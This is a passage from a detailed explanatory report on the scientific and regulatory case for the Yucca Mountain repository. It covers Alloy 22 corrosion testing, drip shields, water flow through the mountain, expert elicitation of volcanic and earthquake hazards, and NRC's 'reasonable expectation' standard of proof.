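Here T is the temperature in kelvins (60°C is 333), R is the gas constant, and E, the activation energy, measures how strongly the rate depends on temperature. The five-year results were too scattered to give a value for E, so DOE took it from short electrical measurements between 60 and 100°C. It then extended the result down to 25°C and up to 200°C, assuming that the metal corrodes by the same mechanism throughout. With DOE's average of about 41 kilojoules per mole, a corrosion rate of 7.5 nanometres a year at 60°C falls to 1.3 at 25°C, which is close to the natural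 temperature of the rock. The tunnels would be near that temperature for most of the million years, so this adjustment multiplies the metal's calculated life several times.

### Sandia repeats the tests

In 2010 Sandia restarted the corrosion tests because the first set was faulty. *Immersion Tests to Evaluate Corrosion of Alloy 22 in Heated Brine Solutions* (Enos and Bryan, 2012) lists sample preparation errors and organic contamination among the problems, and confirms that DOE had used the data from the first tests in its performance assessment. The results had also looked chemically odd, because the metal corroded fastest in alkaline water, where its protective film should hold, and more slowly in acid, where the film should dissolve.

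The new tests lasted two years and used the same metal, repolished. Enos and Bryan reported in *The Long Term Corrosion Performance of Alloy 22 in Heated Brine Solutions* that this time the acid corroded the metal, by about 46 nanometres a year at 60°C and 457 at 90°C. The acid had no measurable effect at room temperature. Corrosion was also too slow to measure in plain salt water, and in the alkaline water at up to 60°C. At 90°C the alkaline water dissolved silica from the glass flasks and coated the samples with it, which ruined that measurement.

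The life of an evenly corroding shell is its thickness divided by the corrosion rate, so the effect of these differences is easy to calculate. The Board gave the Alloy 22 shell's thickness as 20 millimetres. DOE's later design used about 25 millimetres, which would last a quarter longer at any given rate.

| Corrosion rate, nanometres a year | Where the rate comes from | Time to corrode through 20 mm |
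|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | DOE, average for creviced pieces at 60°C | 2.7 million years |
| 24 | DOE, highest rate | 830,000 years |
| 46 | Enos and Bryan, acid at 60°C | 440,000 years |
| 100 | Round figure for comparison | 200,000 years |
| 457 | Enos and Bryan, acid at 90°C | 44,000 years |

The bottom row is not a forecast, because acid this strong might never form on most packages, and DOE expected their average temperature to fall below boiling about 1,000 years after closure. In the milder waters, the new rates were lower than the ones DOE had used. DOE had seen no clear effect of water chemistry in its own data, so it applied one set of rates to every kind of water, but the repeat tests suggest that chemistry can change the rate more than a hundredfold.

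They also changed the temperature adjustment. The electrical measurements behind it had been so scattered that E could have been anywhere from about 3 to 60 kilojoules per mole. At 25°C, that range gives corrosion rates from 6.5 down to 0.6 nanometres a year. Enos and Bryan measured 73 kilojoules per mole in the acid, above the earlier range. A higher value makes the metal corrode more slowly once it is cool, so the correction could favour DOE in the long run, but nobody could have known that from the first set of data.

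Neither set could rule out a process that takes centuries to begin. Some corrosion scientists had suggested that traces of sulphur in the alloy would collect under the film as the metal dissolved, and eventually break it down. Enos and Bryan looked for a layer of sulphur and found none. Two years in the hot acid dissolved about 900 nanometres of metal, as much as 120 years would at DOE's average rate, so the test was better than its length suggests. But 120 years is still a tiny part of the compliance period, and the film was already unstable under the test conditions.

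### Salty dust on hot metal

All these figures are for general corrosion, which thins the metal evenly. Localized corrosion attacks a few spots and can go much faster. Inside a crevice, the oxygen that maintains the film runs out. The dissolving metal makes the trapped water acidic and chloride moves in from outside, forming concentrated hydrochloric acid, which attacks the film further, and the process can then sustain itself.

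Localized corrosion needs liquid water. The packages would peak at 160 to 180°C in DOE's design, but liquid could still form on them because some salts absorb vapour from the air until they dissolve, a process called deliquescence, and salty dust would settle on the packages before closure. In November 2003 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board concluded that brines rich in calcium and magnesium chloride would probably start widespread localized corrosion during the first 1,000 years, and that this corrosion would perforate the packages. The Board thought DOE could avoid the problem by keeping the packages below 95°C. Margaret Chu, who ran DOE's waste office, had already seen the main conclusion in a letter that October. According to the Las Vegas Sun, she answered that the data did not support "such definitive conclusions".

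Eight months later the Board reversed itself, after hearing evidence at a meeting in May 2004 that the dust would contain very little calcium chloride. DOE's contractors had spent years testing the metal in a brine that the site's chemistry made practically impossible. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2004) called those tests "of limited relevance" and urged geochemists and corrosion scientists to work together more closely.

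The dispute then moved to other salts. DOE had found that mixtures of sodium and potassium chlorides and nitrates could form brine at 200°C or more, and the dust would probably contain these salts. Nitrate helps protect the film, so the outcome depended on the ratio of nitrate to chloride.

DOE proposed to leave this kind of corrosion out of its model if the answer to any of five questions was no: could the brines form, would they last, would they be corrosive, would they start localized corrosion, and would that corrosion get through the shell? The Board held a workshop on the subject in September 2006. According to the account its chairman forwarded to DOE (Garrick, 2007), the participants seemed to agree only that the brines could form. One team had found localized corrosion at 160 and 220°C even with seven times as much nitrate as chloride. Another had found none at 150 to 180°C, but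 had measured general corrosion of 1,000 to 10,000 nanometres a year. The first team had used sealed vessels and the second had let acid gases escape, and nobody knew which was closer to conditions in the tunnels.

The Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, argued that even if holes started, they would slow down as they deepened. It used the formula

depth = k × tⁿ

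where t is time, k is a constant, and n is below 1 if the corrosion slows. With n = 0.5, the deepest hole would reach 5 millimetres in 200 years. On the same curve it would get through 20 millimetres in 3,200 years, whereas at a steady rate (n = 1) it would take 800. The Institute thought experiments pointed to an n of about 0.1 and a hole of less than 1 millimetre after 2,000 years. Two Board members who specialised in corrosion distrusted such results. They wrote that crevice corrosion seldom stops by itself in industry, and that in the project's own tests, changing the material that formed the crevice from ceramic to plastic had greatly changed the damage. They called it "highly questionable" to rule the process out by laboratory tests.

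In July 2007 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2007) added that dust from an experimental heated tunnel seemed to have lost nitrate, and asked DOE to show that the protective nitrate would persist. Sproat (2007), by then the head of DOE's waste office, replied that the dust probably reflected the tunnel's concrete lining. He accepted that experiments had given conflicting results on which acid escapes faster from the brine. His main argument was that the corrosion would run out of chemicals, because the brine could form a layer at most 0.018 millimetres thick and no more salt would arrive once the dust had settled.

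This was DOE's best argument, because it limits the total damage without needing an exponent from a short test. But Garrick had sensibly suggested putting the process in the model anyway to see whether it changed the dose. That would have given people outside the specialists' dispute a number they could check. DOE left the process out of the 2008 application.

Other tests suggested that the alloy might crack. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Scientists say metal in nuclear casks could corrode dangerously fast* described an experiment in which a bent piece cracked almost through in 15 days, in heat and moisture with traces of lead and mercury. The mountain's rock contains small amounts of both. As with the calcium chloride, this kind of test can reveal a weakness in the metal, but only geochemists can judge whether the packages would ever be exposed to such water.

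### Shields for a later generation to install

Water dripping from the roof could also start localized corrosion. DOE's model allowed for this only where a drip shield had failed, so the case for the packages depended partly on the titanium shields above them. DOE took its corrosion rates for the titanium plates from two-and-a-half-year tests and checked them against five-year results for a similar alloy. Even at the highest measured rate, corrosion on both sides would take more than 150,000 years to destroy a shield.

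A more immediate doubt is whether the shields would ever be installed. DOE planned to do this just before closing the repository, around 2117, long after the first waste had arrived. Remote-controlled machines would have to place about 11,600 interlocking shields in hot, radioactive tunnels that had been ageing for decades. The Las Vegas Sun (2005) put the cost at $6 billion, which a government a century from now would have to find in order to protect people thousands of years later.

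DOE allowed for mistakes in making and placing the shields, and expected fewer than one to fail early. But all seven cases behind its projected dose assumed that someone would install the shields, which depends on future budgets that corrosion tests can't predict. NRC could refuse to let DOE close the repository without shields, but the waste would already be in the mountain by then.

### A wetter mountain than expected

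The composition of Alloy 22 is known, but hydrologists had to use boreholes and a few tunnels to infer how water flows through hundreds of metres of cracked rock. In the 1980s they thought that between 0.5 and 4.5 millimetres of water a year soaked into the mountain. They believed that much of it ran sideways above the repository, and that most of the rest seeped slowly through the pores of the rock or ran down faults. They expected water to enter the ordinary fractures only when the pores beside them were full.

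Alan Flint and colleagues, in *Evolution of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001), traced how evidence overturned this view. Measurements in shallow boreholes, temperatures at depth and pockets of trapped water all pointed to more infiltration, and later estimates of the average were around 5 to 10 millimetres a year. The pores at the level of the repository could not carry that much, so some of the water had to be running down fractures. The fracture flow mattered more than the higher average, because water that takes thousands of years to move through pores can cover the same distance through fractures in decades.

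Chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine, seemed to show that some water had moved quickly down through the mountain. American nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s released large amounts of it into the air, and rain brought it down around the world. In the 1990s June Fabryka-Martin and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory found unusually high levels in a few places in the exploratory tunnel, mostly near faults. If the chlorine came from the bombs, some water had travelled about 300 metres down in less than 50 years.

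DOE asked the US Geological Survey to check. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysed new samples from the same fault zones and found no sign of bomb chlorine, while Los Alamos continued to find high levels in some of its own samples. The laboratories had extracted the chlorine differently, and vigorous extraction can dilute a recent signal with old chlorine from inside the rock. However, the joint study ended in 2006 without fully explaining the disagreement. The dose projection did not depend on resolving the disagreement, because DOE had by then included fast flow through fractures in its model. The answer might have mattered a great deal under NRC's abandoned test for groundwater travel time.

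DOE expected most of the water that reached a tunnel to flow around it rather than drip in, because capillary forces would hold the water in the rock, as they do in a sponge. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board agreed that this would reduce dripping but doubted that it would work everywhere, particularly where the tunnels had begun to collapse. It also noted that a sealed section of one tunnel had contained liquid water, the source of which was still uncertain.

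### The case against validation

Hydrologists were already arguing about what a successful test of such a model proves. Konikow and Bredehoeft, in *Ground-Water Models Cannot Be Validated* (1992), pointed out that modellers adjust the unknown properties of the rock until the model reproduces the water levels in wells. A good match is therefore partly a result of the adjustment, and a quite different model might match equally well. In a simple aquifer, for example, the calculated water levels depend on W/T, where W is the rate at which water soaks in and T is how easily the rock transmits it. If both double, every water level stays the same, but the water and any contamination in it move twice as fast. Konikow and Bredehoeft held that observations can refute a model but never prove it, and wanted colleagues to stop using the word "validated" because the public would take it to mean "correct".

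Two years later Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz generalized the argument in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They defined verifying a claim as establishing that it is true. People can do this in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where they know everything relevant, but a mountain is an open system. Nobody can measure all of its properties, the measurements rest on further assumptions, and two errors in a model can cancel out and produce the right answer. Agreement with observation therefore only confirms a model to some degree. More numerous and varied tests strengthen the confirmation but never make it complete. They thought such models were most useful for challenging existing ideas and showing what needs more study.

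The logic is sound, but it applies to every model of the physical world, including those engineers use to design bridges. People trust bridge models because they have been tested on thousands of bridges, and weather forecasters learn every day how far off their forecasts were. A repository model lacks this feedback, which is a bigger problem than the impossibility of proving it correct.

In *The Conceptualization Model Problem: Surprise* (2005), Bredehoeft later collected cases in which new data had made the accepted conceptual model of a site untenable. He estimated that this happens in 20 to 30 percent of model analyses, but acknowledged that the data were limited. One such surprise occurred at Yucca Mountain, where the accepted model changed from slow water flow through pores to fast flow through fractures.

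His figure gives a rough test of DOE's margin. Suppose there was a 1 in 4 chance that DOE's basic picture was wrong, and that a correct one would give a peak mean dose of D mrem. With DOE's projection of 2 mrem for the other 3 in 4, the overall mean would be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × D, which reaches the 100 mrem limit when D is about 394. The repository would therefore comply unless the correct dose was nearly 200 times DOE's projection. That is a large error, though DOE itself had projected several hundred mrem in 2000.

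Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher who co-wrote the 1994 paper, had argued in her book *Burying Uncertainty* (1993) that the assessments of Yucca Mountain repeatedly treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, and that technical language hid the value judgements involved. She wanted to keep the waste in monitored, retrievable storage for about a century and decide later what to do with it. Her criticism applies fairly well to DOE's decision to leave out corrosion under dust, since Sproat called the current understanding adequate while accepting that important data conflicted. But her alternative, like the drip shields, also depends on a forecast about later generations. It assumes that people will still be willing and able to look after the waste.

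### What could justify confidence

In a 1992 reply to Konikow and Bredehoeft, de Marsily, Combes and Goblet said they would settle for "engineering confidence" rather than certainty. A model only needs to be good enough for one decision, and DOE's projected dose was far enough below the limit to leave room for large errors. This argument makes proof unnecessary, but it does not show that the error is smaller than the margin, because the margin was calculated with the same model.

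DOE also tried to make its errors harmless by choosing pessimistic values, such as the rates from the creviced pieces. This works well when scientists know which direction is pessimistic and have tested the worst conditions. The calcium chloride tests were far harsher than conditions at the site, while the original acid tests made acid look much milder than it is. An assumption is a safe bound only if the understanding behind it is right, so this approach handles uncertain numbers much better than it handles a misunderstanding of the chemistry.

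Natural analogues, old deposits that resemble part of a repository, are the only evidence that comes close to covering the required length of time. Sandia's *Total System Performance Assessment Model/Analysis for the License Application* used the Nopal I uranium deposit at Peña Blanca in Mexico, which lies in volcanic tuff in a dry climate, and included measurements of uranium in nearby wells. It also compared calculated ashfall with the ash around Cerro Negro, a volcano in Nicaragua. Such comparisons can expose a process that everyone has overlooked. But nobody knows exactly how much uranium Nopal I once held or how much water has passed through it, and deposits that dissolved completely can't be studied. Analogues are weakest for Alloy 22, the barrier DOE relied on most, because it has no close natural equivalent. Josephinite, a nickel-iron metal found in Oregon, has survived for millions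 of years, but it lacks the chromium that gives Alloy 22 its protective film.

Independent work revealed more, especially new measurements by a different team, which can show more than a second model can. Livermore's samples put the chlorine-36 finding in doubt, and Sandia's two years of new corrosion tests showed that the original data did not reflect the effect of acid.

Peer reviewers can find faulty reasoning more easily than they can find a contaminated tank. DOE commissioned a review of the package metals, which finished in February 2002. *Waste Package Materials* collects the specialists' separate papers on passive films, crevices and dust. DOE said the review had helped it focus its tests, but that it had not used the review directly to build its models. The Board's exchanges with DOE did more, since they exposed years of irrelevant testing and led the Board to withdraw one of its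 conclusions. But the Board could only advise, and when it and DOE still disagreed in 2007, DOE decided what went into the model.

NRC's rules also required DOE to keep checking its assumptions until closure, a process called performance confirmation. Testing samples left in real tunnels for a century would measure general corrosion far better than testing them for five years in a tank. But for decades before closure, DOE would blow air through the tunnels, keeping the packages cooler and drier. The packages would reach their highest temperatures several decades after closure, when the monitoring that NRC required had ended.

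## Expert judgment on volcanoes and earthquakes

Technicians could measure corrosion by weighing metal samples, but no experiment could show how often magma would enter the repository or how hard the rarest earthquakes would shake it. A small volcano, Lathrop Wells, erupted about 80,000 years ago some 20 kilometres south of the site (Hinze, Marsh and colleagues, 2008, *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain*), but eruptions in the area have been too rare to give a reliable average rate. DOE therefore used expert elicitation, a formal procedure for turning specialists' judgments into probabilities. The estimated probability of magma entering the repository was just above the level below which DOE could ignore an event. At very low probabilities, the earthquake study's estimates of shaking were so high that DOE later capped them.

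### NRC's guidance on asking experts

NRC's staff were wary of elicitation. In 1989 they complained that DOE's plan for studying the site relied on it too heavily in place of data, and they later criticised two elicitations that DOE had run. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, set out what the staff would accept. They wanted DOE to use experts only after it had found other ways of getting the information impractical. DOE should then consider a formal elicitation if at least one of these conditions held:

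- DOE could not reasonably obtain the data or carry out the analysis.
- The uncertainty was large and mattered to whether the repository complied.
- More than one conceptual model fitted the data.
- Somebody had to judge whether a deliberately pessimistic assumption was pessimistic enough.

The guidance describes nine steps, beginning with a precise statement of the question. DOE recruits organisers who understand how the assessment will use the answers, and others trained in probability and the psychology of judgment. The organisers then choose the specialists, looking for varied training and approaches. Each specialist must agree to have their name published beside their judgments and must disclose conflicts of interest. The staff did not exclude DOE's scientists or contractors. So few people worked in some fields that most had probably already been involved with one of the parties. The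 staff asked for a balanced panel.

The specialists break the question into smaller ones, receive the same background material and practise expressing their beliefs as probabilities. They also learn about common errors, such as the tendency to fix on a central value and give too narrow a range around it. Asking about the extremes can reduce this error. Each specialist then answers in private and explains the reasoning. Afterwards the organisers show each specialist what the answers imply, and anyone may revise an answer if the reason is recorded.

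NRC's staff insisted that DOE keep every expert's individual judgment, so that a reviewer could trace its effect on the combined result. A consensus without that record would generally not be good enough for a licence. The staff did not require DOE to combine the judgments or prescribe a formula for doing so, though they thought that a process like this one would tend to favour equal weights. If new data could change the experts' opinions, DOE would have to re-examine the results.

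Nevada objected to DOE's guidelines for expert elicitation in 1995. In May 1996 it told NRC that NRC's draft guidance generally addressed those concerns. But the guidance covers only how to collect opinions, and NRC's staff warned that even a careful elicitation might produce judgments too weak to meet DOE's burden of proof.

### Ten volcanologists

DOE ran its main volcanic study in 1995 and 1996. Ten specialists estimated the yearly chance that a dike, a sheet of magma rising through a crack, would cut through the repository. They drew on data the project had gathered over about 15 years, according to *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada*. The full results are in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (1996).

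The simplest model in the study amounts to

yearly chance = (N/T) × (a/A)

where N is the number of volcanic events in a region over the past T years and A is the region's area. The remaining term, a, is the area of the repository, enlarged to include nearby places from which a dike could still reach it. With invented values of five events in a million years, a region of 2,500 square kilometres and an enlarged repository of 7.5, the chance is 1.5 in 100 million a year. If an expert believes that one volcano lies buried for every visible one, N doubles and so does the answer. If the expert draws a region twice as large that contains no more volcanoes, the answer halves.

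The experts disagreed about all these choices. Some counted events over the past one or two million years, others over five or ten million. George Walker allowed for up to four hidden events for each observed one. Michael Sheridan thought the Lathrop Wells eruption might not have finished. Seven of the ten assumed a steady average rate, and the other three also considered a rate that changes with time.

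Location mattered too, because many of the area's volcanoes are in Crater Flat, a basin just west of the mountain. Models that spread future volcanoes evenly over a region including the repository gave the highest probabilities. Models that divided the area into zones usually kept the highest rate inside Crater Flat, and they gave the lowest probabilities. Smoothing methods let the high rate spread gradually beyond the edge of the basin.

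Most experts gave weight to several alternatives. The analysts arranged these as a logic tree, in which each path from trunk to tip is one complete set of assumptions, and multiplied the weights along each path to get its probability. Each expert's answer was therefore a distribution, and the table gives its mean and 90 percent range.

| Expert | Mean, chances in 100 million a year | 90 percent range |
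|---|---|---|
| Wendell Duffield | 0.16 | 0.009 to 0.43 |
| Alexander McBirney | 0.43 | 0.07 to 1.8 |
| George Walker | 0.58 | 0.10 to 1.5 |
| Mel Kuntz | 0.99 | 0.03 to 3.1 |
| Bruce Crowe | 1.1 | 0.07 to 3.5 |
| Richard Carlson | 1.4 | 0.10 to 4.5 |
| Richard Fisher | 1.8 | 0.34 to 4.1 |
| Michael Sheridan | 1.8 | 0.29 to 4.7 |
| William Hackett | 3.0 | 0.56 to 7.8 |
| George Thompson | 3.3 | 0.72 to 7.4 |
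| All ten, equally weighted | 1.5 | 0.05 to 4.9 |

Thompson's mean is about 20 times Duffield's, but disagreement between experts accounted for only about a third of the variance in the combined result. The rest came from the uncertainty each expert expressed, and the largest source of that uncertainty was the difficulty of estimating a rate from so few eruptions.

### Just above the threshold

Smistad, Tynan and Swift (2001), in *Consideration of Disruptive Events for the Yucca Mountain Site Recommendation Report*, put the mean annual probability at 1.6 in 100 million after adjusting it for a revised repository layout. This was above the legal threshold of 1 in 100 million, so DOE had to include magma in its performance assessment. Six of the ten experts had means above the threshold and four had means below it, though Kuntz's was only 1 percent below.

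Because the result is so close to the threshold, the way the experts' answers are combined can determine whether DOE must include the event. Suppose nine experts say 0.5 in 100 million and a tenth says 10 in 100 million. The mean is (9 × 0.5 + 10)/10 = 1.45, so DOE must include the event, but the median is 0.5, so DOE may leave it out. The tenth expert alone can raise the mean above the threshold by giving any figure above 5.5, but can't raise the median, however high the figure.

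As with doses, the mean is the better measure of risk if each expert is equally likely to be right. The median would not reflect a 10 percent chance that the danger is 20 times greater than most of the panel believes. But the experts may not be equally credible, and a single careless answer can dominate the mean. NRC's requirement to keep the individual judgments lets a reviewer see when one person produced the result and ask why.

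In the real study, the choice of average did not change the legal outcome. The median of the ten means is about 1.25 in 100 million and their geometric mean is about 1.07, both above the threshold. A different model of the volcanoes would have changed the outcome. When the analysts treated each volcano as a point instead of a dike several kilometres long, the combined mean fell to 0.57, below the threshold. The dike model is more realistic, since a dike can reach the repository from a volcano some distance away.

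The figure also depended on the repository's design. Swift, Gaither and colleagues (2002), in *Supplemental Performance Analyses for Igneous Activity and Human Intrusion*, reported that a cooler layout 3,300 metres longer would raise the probability by 70 percent. They also reported that DOE had reinterpreted the available information and raised the chance that magma reaching the repository would erupt through it from 0.36 to 0.77. Multiplying these values by 1.6 in 100 million gives a probability of an eruption through the repository of 0.6 in 100 million before the change and 1.2 in 100 million after it. DOE modelled eruptions both times, but if it had screened them as a separate event, the reinterpretation would have moved them from below the threshold to above it.

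The same revision changed the assumed wind speeds, the number of possible vents and the factors for converting contamination into dose. Together with the higher chance of eruption, these changes multiplied the early eruption dose by about 25, to a peak of roughly 0.1 mrem a year. The dose depended as much on DOE's assumptions about what would happen after a dike reached the repository as on the expert panel's estimate of the chance that one would.

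The threshold had much less effect on whether the repository would meet the dose limits. When intrusions are rare, the mean dose from magma rises in proportion to their probability. According to NRC, DOE had found in an earlier version of the assessment that a yearly chance of 10 in 100 million raised the dose in year 10,000 about sixfold, to 0.15 mrem. In the 2008 application, magma contributed about 0.065 mrem in that year, so an intrusion would have to be more than 200 times as likely for magma alone to reach the 15 mrem limit. If the combined mean had been 0.9 in 100 million, DOE could have left magma out, and the projected dose in year 10,000 would have fallen from 0.24 mrem to about 0.18 mrem. But the application would then not have had to show that people living after an intrusion could receive hundreds of millirem a year.

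### New data and a wider range

In 1999 an aerial magnetic survey suggested that more volcanoes might lie buried near the mountain than the 1996 panel had considered. DOE convened a new elicitation in 2004 and paid for a more detailed survey, drilling and dating, which finished in 2006. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008) reports that most of the buried lava was more than about five million years old. The youngest buried group, 20 to 25 kilometres south of the mountain, was about 3.9 million years old, and nobody found lava that young to the east.

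These findings were reassuring, yet the new 90 percent range ran from about 0.06 to 10 in 100 million a year, with an upper end twice as high as in 1996. The experts had considered a wider variety of models, including more complex shapes for the dikes, partly because of the new data. More evidence usually narrows a range, so the widening suggests that the 1996 panel had been somewhat overconfident. The median fell slightly, and the mean rose only slightly after ten years and an expensive search for buried volcanoes, which is a point in favour of the original result.

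The update came too late for the licence application. NRC's *Transmittal of Second Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) Report* (2008) dates the final report to September 2008, three months after DOE had applied. The application instead used the 1996 result, adjusted for the layout, which gave a mean of 1.7 in 100 million.

### Earthquakes beyond the record

The 1998 earthquake study used more people, with six teams of three specialists assessing the faults and seven other specialists estimating how strongly the ground would shake. The teams considered about 20 faults within 20 kilometres of the site and up to 36 farther away, according to *Earthquake Hazards at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*. The main local faults slip by 0.001 to 0.05 millimetres a year on average, and each produces a large earthquake once every 10,000 to more than 100,000 years.

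Smistad and colleagues reported that in 2001 DOE expected ground shaking to do no significant damage to the packages or drip shields in the first 10,000 years, and left such damage out of its dose calculation. By 2008, ground shaking accounted for 71 percent of the small dose projected for year 10,000, and how hard the ground might shake had become one of the main questions in the assessment.

Engineers normally design buildings for much more frequent earthquakes than the ones DOE had to consider. It had to extend the results to shaking with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million. Two earthquakes of the same size at the same distance can shake a site very differently, and specialists usually describe this scatter with a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit. An invented example shows what follows. Suppose a nearby fault produces a large earthquake once in 10,000 years, with a typical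 peak acceleration of 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. The 1 in 100 million level is then the shaking that only 1 in 10,000 of these earthquakes exceeds. If the natural logarithm of the acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.6, that level is

0.5 g × exp(3.72 × 0.6) ≈ 4.7 g

where 3.72 is the number of standard deviations that a normal distribution exceeds once in 10,000 times. No specialist in this example has to believe that the ground can shake at 4.7 g. The formula produces the figure by extending a curve, fitted to ordinary earthquakes, far beyond the records.

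Averaging the experts' estimates can make the problem worse. Suppose six of the seven shaking specialists choose a standard deviation of 0.6 and the seventh chooses 0.8. The seventh then expects about 26 times as many of these earthquakes to exceed 4.7 g as each of the others does, and so accounts for about four-fifths of the panel's average probability of such shaking. One member could therefore largely determine the panel's estimate for extreme shaking even if all seven agreed closely about ordinary earthquakes.

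Many specialists thought the ground motions DOE obtained in this way were physically impossible. A fault can release only a limited amount of stress, and rock breaks if shaking strains it too far. The elicitation had followed an accepted procedure, but the calculation included no physical upper limit.

DOE used the condition of the mountain's rock to cap the predicted ground motions. The tuff around the planned tunnels contains many cavities left by gas, which make it relatively weak, and geologists had found no sign that earthquakes had ever shattered it. Laboratory tests and computer models gave an estimate of how much strain would break such rock, and therefore of how strong the shaking would have to be. DOE then reduced the predicted motions that would have broken the rock.

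This was an improvement because it tested the extrapolation against what had or had not happened at the site. But the rock around the planned tunnels is only about 13 million years old. If shattering earthquakes came at an average rate of 1 in a million a year, the chance of finding the rock intact today would be e⁻¹³, about 1 in 440,000. At 1 in 10 million a year, the chance is 27 percent, and at 1 in 100 million it is 88 percent. Intact rock is therefore strong evidence against the most frequent of these rates but almost none against the rarest. At 1 in 100 million a year, the cap has to depend mainly on physical arguments about how much stress faults and rock can carry, which are good but separate from the evidence of the intact rock.

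### Scoring the experts

Researchers usually judge a forecaster by comparing many forecasts with what happened, as they can with some short-term forecasts about AI. They can't do this for the yearly chance of a dike, because if the true figure is 1.5 in 100 million, the average wait for one is about 67 million years.

Some researchers have suggested that dikes could cut through the repository area as often as once in a million years. At that rate, the rock should contain about 13 dikes, but geologists have found none. By the same calculation as for the earthquakes, the absence of dikes makes the highest published estimates implausible unless volcanic activity has increased greatly. It doesn't show whether Duffield or Thompson was closer to the truth, because both of their estimates make it likely that the site would have no dikes.

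Agreement within the panel is also weaker evidence than it looks. The ten experts worked through the questions together before answering them separately, and they all used much the same maps, dates and counts of volcanoes, so an error in these data would have affected all of them. Kotra and colleagues had recommended choosing experts from different institutions, because people with similar backgrounds tend to make similar assumptions. That can bring in different readings of the evidence, but it doesn't make up for missing evidence. The 1996 panel had allowed for some buried volcanoes, for example, but the magnetic survey that suggested there might be more wasn't done until 1999.

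DOE's analysts examined whether a different panel would have given a different answer. They recalculated the result for every possible smaller group of the ten experts and found that the mean varied little once a group had more than five members. They also simulated 1,000 new panels by drawing ten names at random from the original list, with repeats allowed. The results were stable, so they concluded that repeating the study would probably not change the answer significantly.

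That is fair for the dose, but less so for the legal threshold. The five lowest means average 0.65 in 100 million, and the five highest average 2.3 in 100 million. If panels of ten were redrawn at random from the means in the table, the combined mean would fall below the threshold about 7 percent of the time. This resampling assumes that the ten experts represent the whole profession, so it leaves out any opinion that none of them held.

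The analysts had aimed to weight the experts equally from the start and decided at the end that the process had justified doing so. Equal weights are simple, and they prevent the organisers from favouring the answers they like. But they give a guess as much weight as a well-founded judgment. Thompson and Hackett together supplied 43 percent of the combined mean. Without them, the mean would have been 1.03 in 100 million, barely above the threshold.

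Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for weighting experts by their performance on test questions. Each expert answers the real questions and also a set of test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each test question, the expert gives a central value and a range. If an expert gives 90 percent ranges for 20 questions, about two of the true answers should fall outside them. If eight do, the expert gets little or no weight, because the chance of a result that poor is about 1 in 2,400 when each range really has a 90 percent chance of containing the true answer. The method also rewards narrow ranges, since anybody can capture the true answers by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight depends on the accuracy score multiplied by the narrowness score.

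This method can expose overconfidence before any eruption happens, which partly answers the objection that nobody can check the experts. It might also have changed the volcanic result, because it often gives most of the weight to a few people. Depending on who scored well, the combined mean could have been anywhere between Duffield's 0.16 and Thompson's 3.3.

Test questions that measure the right skill are hard to find, but DOE had some unusually good ones available. Before the drilling that finished in 2006, it could have asked each volcanologist how many of the magnetic anomalies were buried volcanoes and how old the lava would be, then scored the answers within two years. A specialist who did badly would have deserved less influence over the number of hidden volcanoes in the model. But even a perfect score would not show that a specialist could distinguish a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million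 from one of 3 in 100 million. That judgment also depends on whether the next million years will resemble the last few million, which drilling cannot establish.

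## The standard of proof and the licence review

No amount of drilling could have shown which volcanologist was right, but the law still required NRC to decide on DOE's application. NRC therefore needed a standard of proof that allowed for things nobody could check. For the period after closure, DOE had to show a "reasonable expectation" that the repository would comply. NRC's staff concluded in October 2014 that DOE had done this, but three months later they advised against authorizing construction, because DOE lacked rights to the land and water. The commissioners who head NRC have never decided whether to authorize construction.

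### Less than absolute proof

Under EPA's definition, in eCFR, a reasonable expectation exists when NRC is satisfied, on the full record before it, that the repository will comply. The definition gives four characteristics of the standard:

- It requires less than absolute proof, which nobody can provide for such a distant future.
- It allows for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections.
- Analysts may not leave out an important quantity simply because it is hard to measure precisely.
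- Analysts should use the full range of reasonable values and not only the extremes.

The definition in NRC's *Reasonable expectation* is almost identical.

The last item limits both Nevada and DOE. Suppose a dose depends on five independent inputs, and an analyst gives each one a value so pessimistic that the true value has only a 5 percent chance of being worse. The chance that all five are really that bad is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. Nevada could not insist on such a calculation, and DOE could not offer one in place of a realistic assessment.

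The standard of "reasonable expectation" does not specify a numerical level of confidence. Uncertainty about a corrosion rate affects the mean dose, which NRC compares with the limit, but doubt about the model itself does not. If a commissioner thought there was a 1 in 5 chance that DOE had misunderstood the mountain so badly that the repository would exceed the limit, the commissioner would have to decide whether the remaining 4 in 5 amounted to a reasonable expectation, because the definition does not settle it.

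The burden of proof was on DOE, so Nevada did not have to prove that the repository would leak. NRC (2003) explained when it issued its plan for the review that the applicant has to demonstrate safety, and the staff judge whether the demonstration is adequate.

### The comparison with reactors

NRC licenses nuclear reactors on "reasonable assurance" that they will not endanger the public. It applied the same standard to Yucca Mountain for the decades before closure, when people would still be working there.

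The Supreme Court had accepted reasonable assurance in 1961, in a case about the Fermi reactor in Michigan. It let construction go ahead with some safety questions unanswered because the regulator would have to make a further safety finding before the reactor could run. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, and its operators shut it down and repaired it. A closed repository offers much less opportunity to discover and correct a mistake.

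Nevada told the D.C. Circuit in 2004 that NRC had unlawfully replaced a tested standard with a vague one. NRC's lawyers replied that there was "no consequential difference" between the two standards, and confirmed in court that they were the same in substance. Nevada welcomed the concession, so the court did not resolve the dispute. The new standard stayed in force without a ruling on whether it was strict enough.

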